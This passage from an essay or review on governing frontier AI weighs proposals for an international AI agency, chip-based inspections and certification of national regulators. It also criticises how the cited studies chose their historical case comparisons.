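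Hatz found several proposals for dividing the work of checking AI companies. Private auditors might examine a company's security and management under public supervision, while government staff tested the most dangerous AI abilities. The FAA's designee system divides work similarly, and it shows how easily a regulator can hand over tasks it meant to keep.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues for a much closer partnership, in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. Belfield uses personal judgment to rank private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility.

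Belfield argues that a purely state-run project is unlikely because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and the government lacks the capacity and recent experience to run anything similar. But allied officials who worked beside company engineers could learn things about design that they would never learn from inspections. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, they would also be partners in a business they were supposed to judge.

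### An IAEA or an ICAO for AI

Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA. It would set standards for frontier AI, monitor whether companies followed them, and share the technology's benefits. Government testing institutes would first compare their results and agree on methods. Later, the agency could try out inspections at data centers, much as the chemical weapons negotiators did at factories. Belfield mentions the OPCW as another model for this kind of work.

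Critics of an IAEA for AI mainly argue that governments do not agree on the danger, that nobody can inspect software the way they inspect uranium, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that governments already share serious concerns about frontier AI and that testing will provide better evidence. Training a model takes huge data centers and scarce chips, even though a trained model may be easy to copy. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield also thinks most assessments of the IAEA are favorable.

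The reply about chips is the strongest, as long as frontier training keeps needing so many of them. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case. Even if the plan worked, inspectors could learn from counting chips that a company was training a large model, but very little about whether the model was dangerous.

Trager and colleagues propose an organization, modeled partly on ICAO, that would certify countries, while each country's own regulator would deal with its companies. Members could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, which would put pressure on governments to join, as the chemical weapons treaty's trade rules did. The plan would keep sensitive technical details within each country, but it would depend on every member having a competent regulator. For countries without one, the organization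 could monitor companies on their behalf. A small shared staff might be the only practical way for most governments to get any testing capacity.

### Too few cases

The cases in Vermeer and Leung include no technology that companies first developed mainly with their own money. Governments paid for the early work on nuclear power, aerospace and the internet and led the early development of encryption, while genetic engineering came largely from publicly funded university research. These comparisons provide a lot of evidence about what happens when knowledge moves from the state to companies, but little about whether it can move the other way.

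For case studies, Vermeer chose technologies that influential people had already suggested as models for AI and that differed from one another. Leung scored seven candidates on economic value, importance to security and breadth of use, and kept the three with the best overall scores. Nuclear technology was not among them because its uses were too narrow. Leung also used the three cases to refine the thesis's model of how technologies develop, so they cannot serve as an independent test of it.

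The 43 works reviewed in Hatz do not solve the problem, because they all draw on the same nuclear history. Several writers in the review warn about this, and also warn that there is no way to see what would have happened if governments had acted differently.

A little arithmetic shows how thin such evidence is. Vermeer describes each technology by four features: whether it is dangerous, whether it has both civilian and military uses, whether it is hard to develop, and whether governments can control its physical parts. If each answer is simply yes or no, there are

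2⁴ = 16

possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Adding whether the state or companies knew first would double the number to 32.

Medicines and chemical weapons are also a hand-picked pair, and both have fairly strong regulators. Banking is a less encouraging case. From the late 1990s, international rules let large banks use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. Supervisors had to approve the models, and these supervisors had legal powers, permanent staff and plenty of data. Yet in 2008 many banks lost far more than their models had implied.

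A better study would list dangerous technologies that companies developed first, such as steam boilers, cars, pesticides and complex financial products, before looking at how well governments regulated them. It could then compare how long regulators took to catch up when they had a legal right to company data and when they did not. The study would still have few cases, but its choice of cases would not depend on how they turned out.
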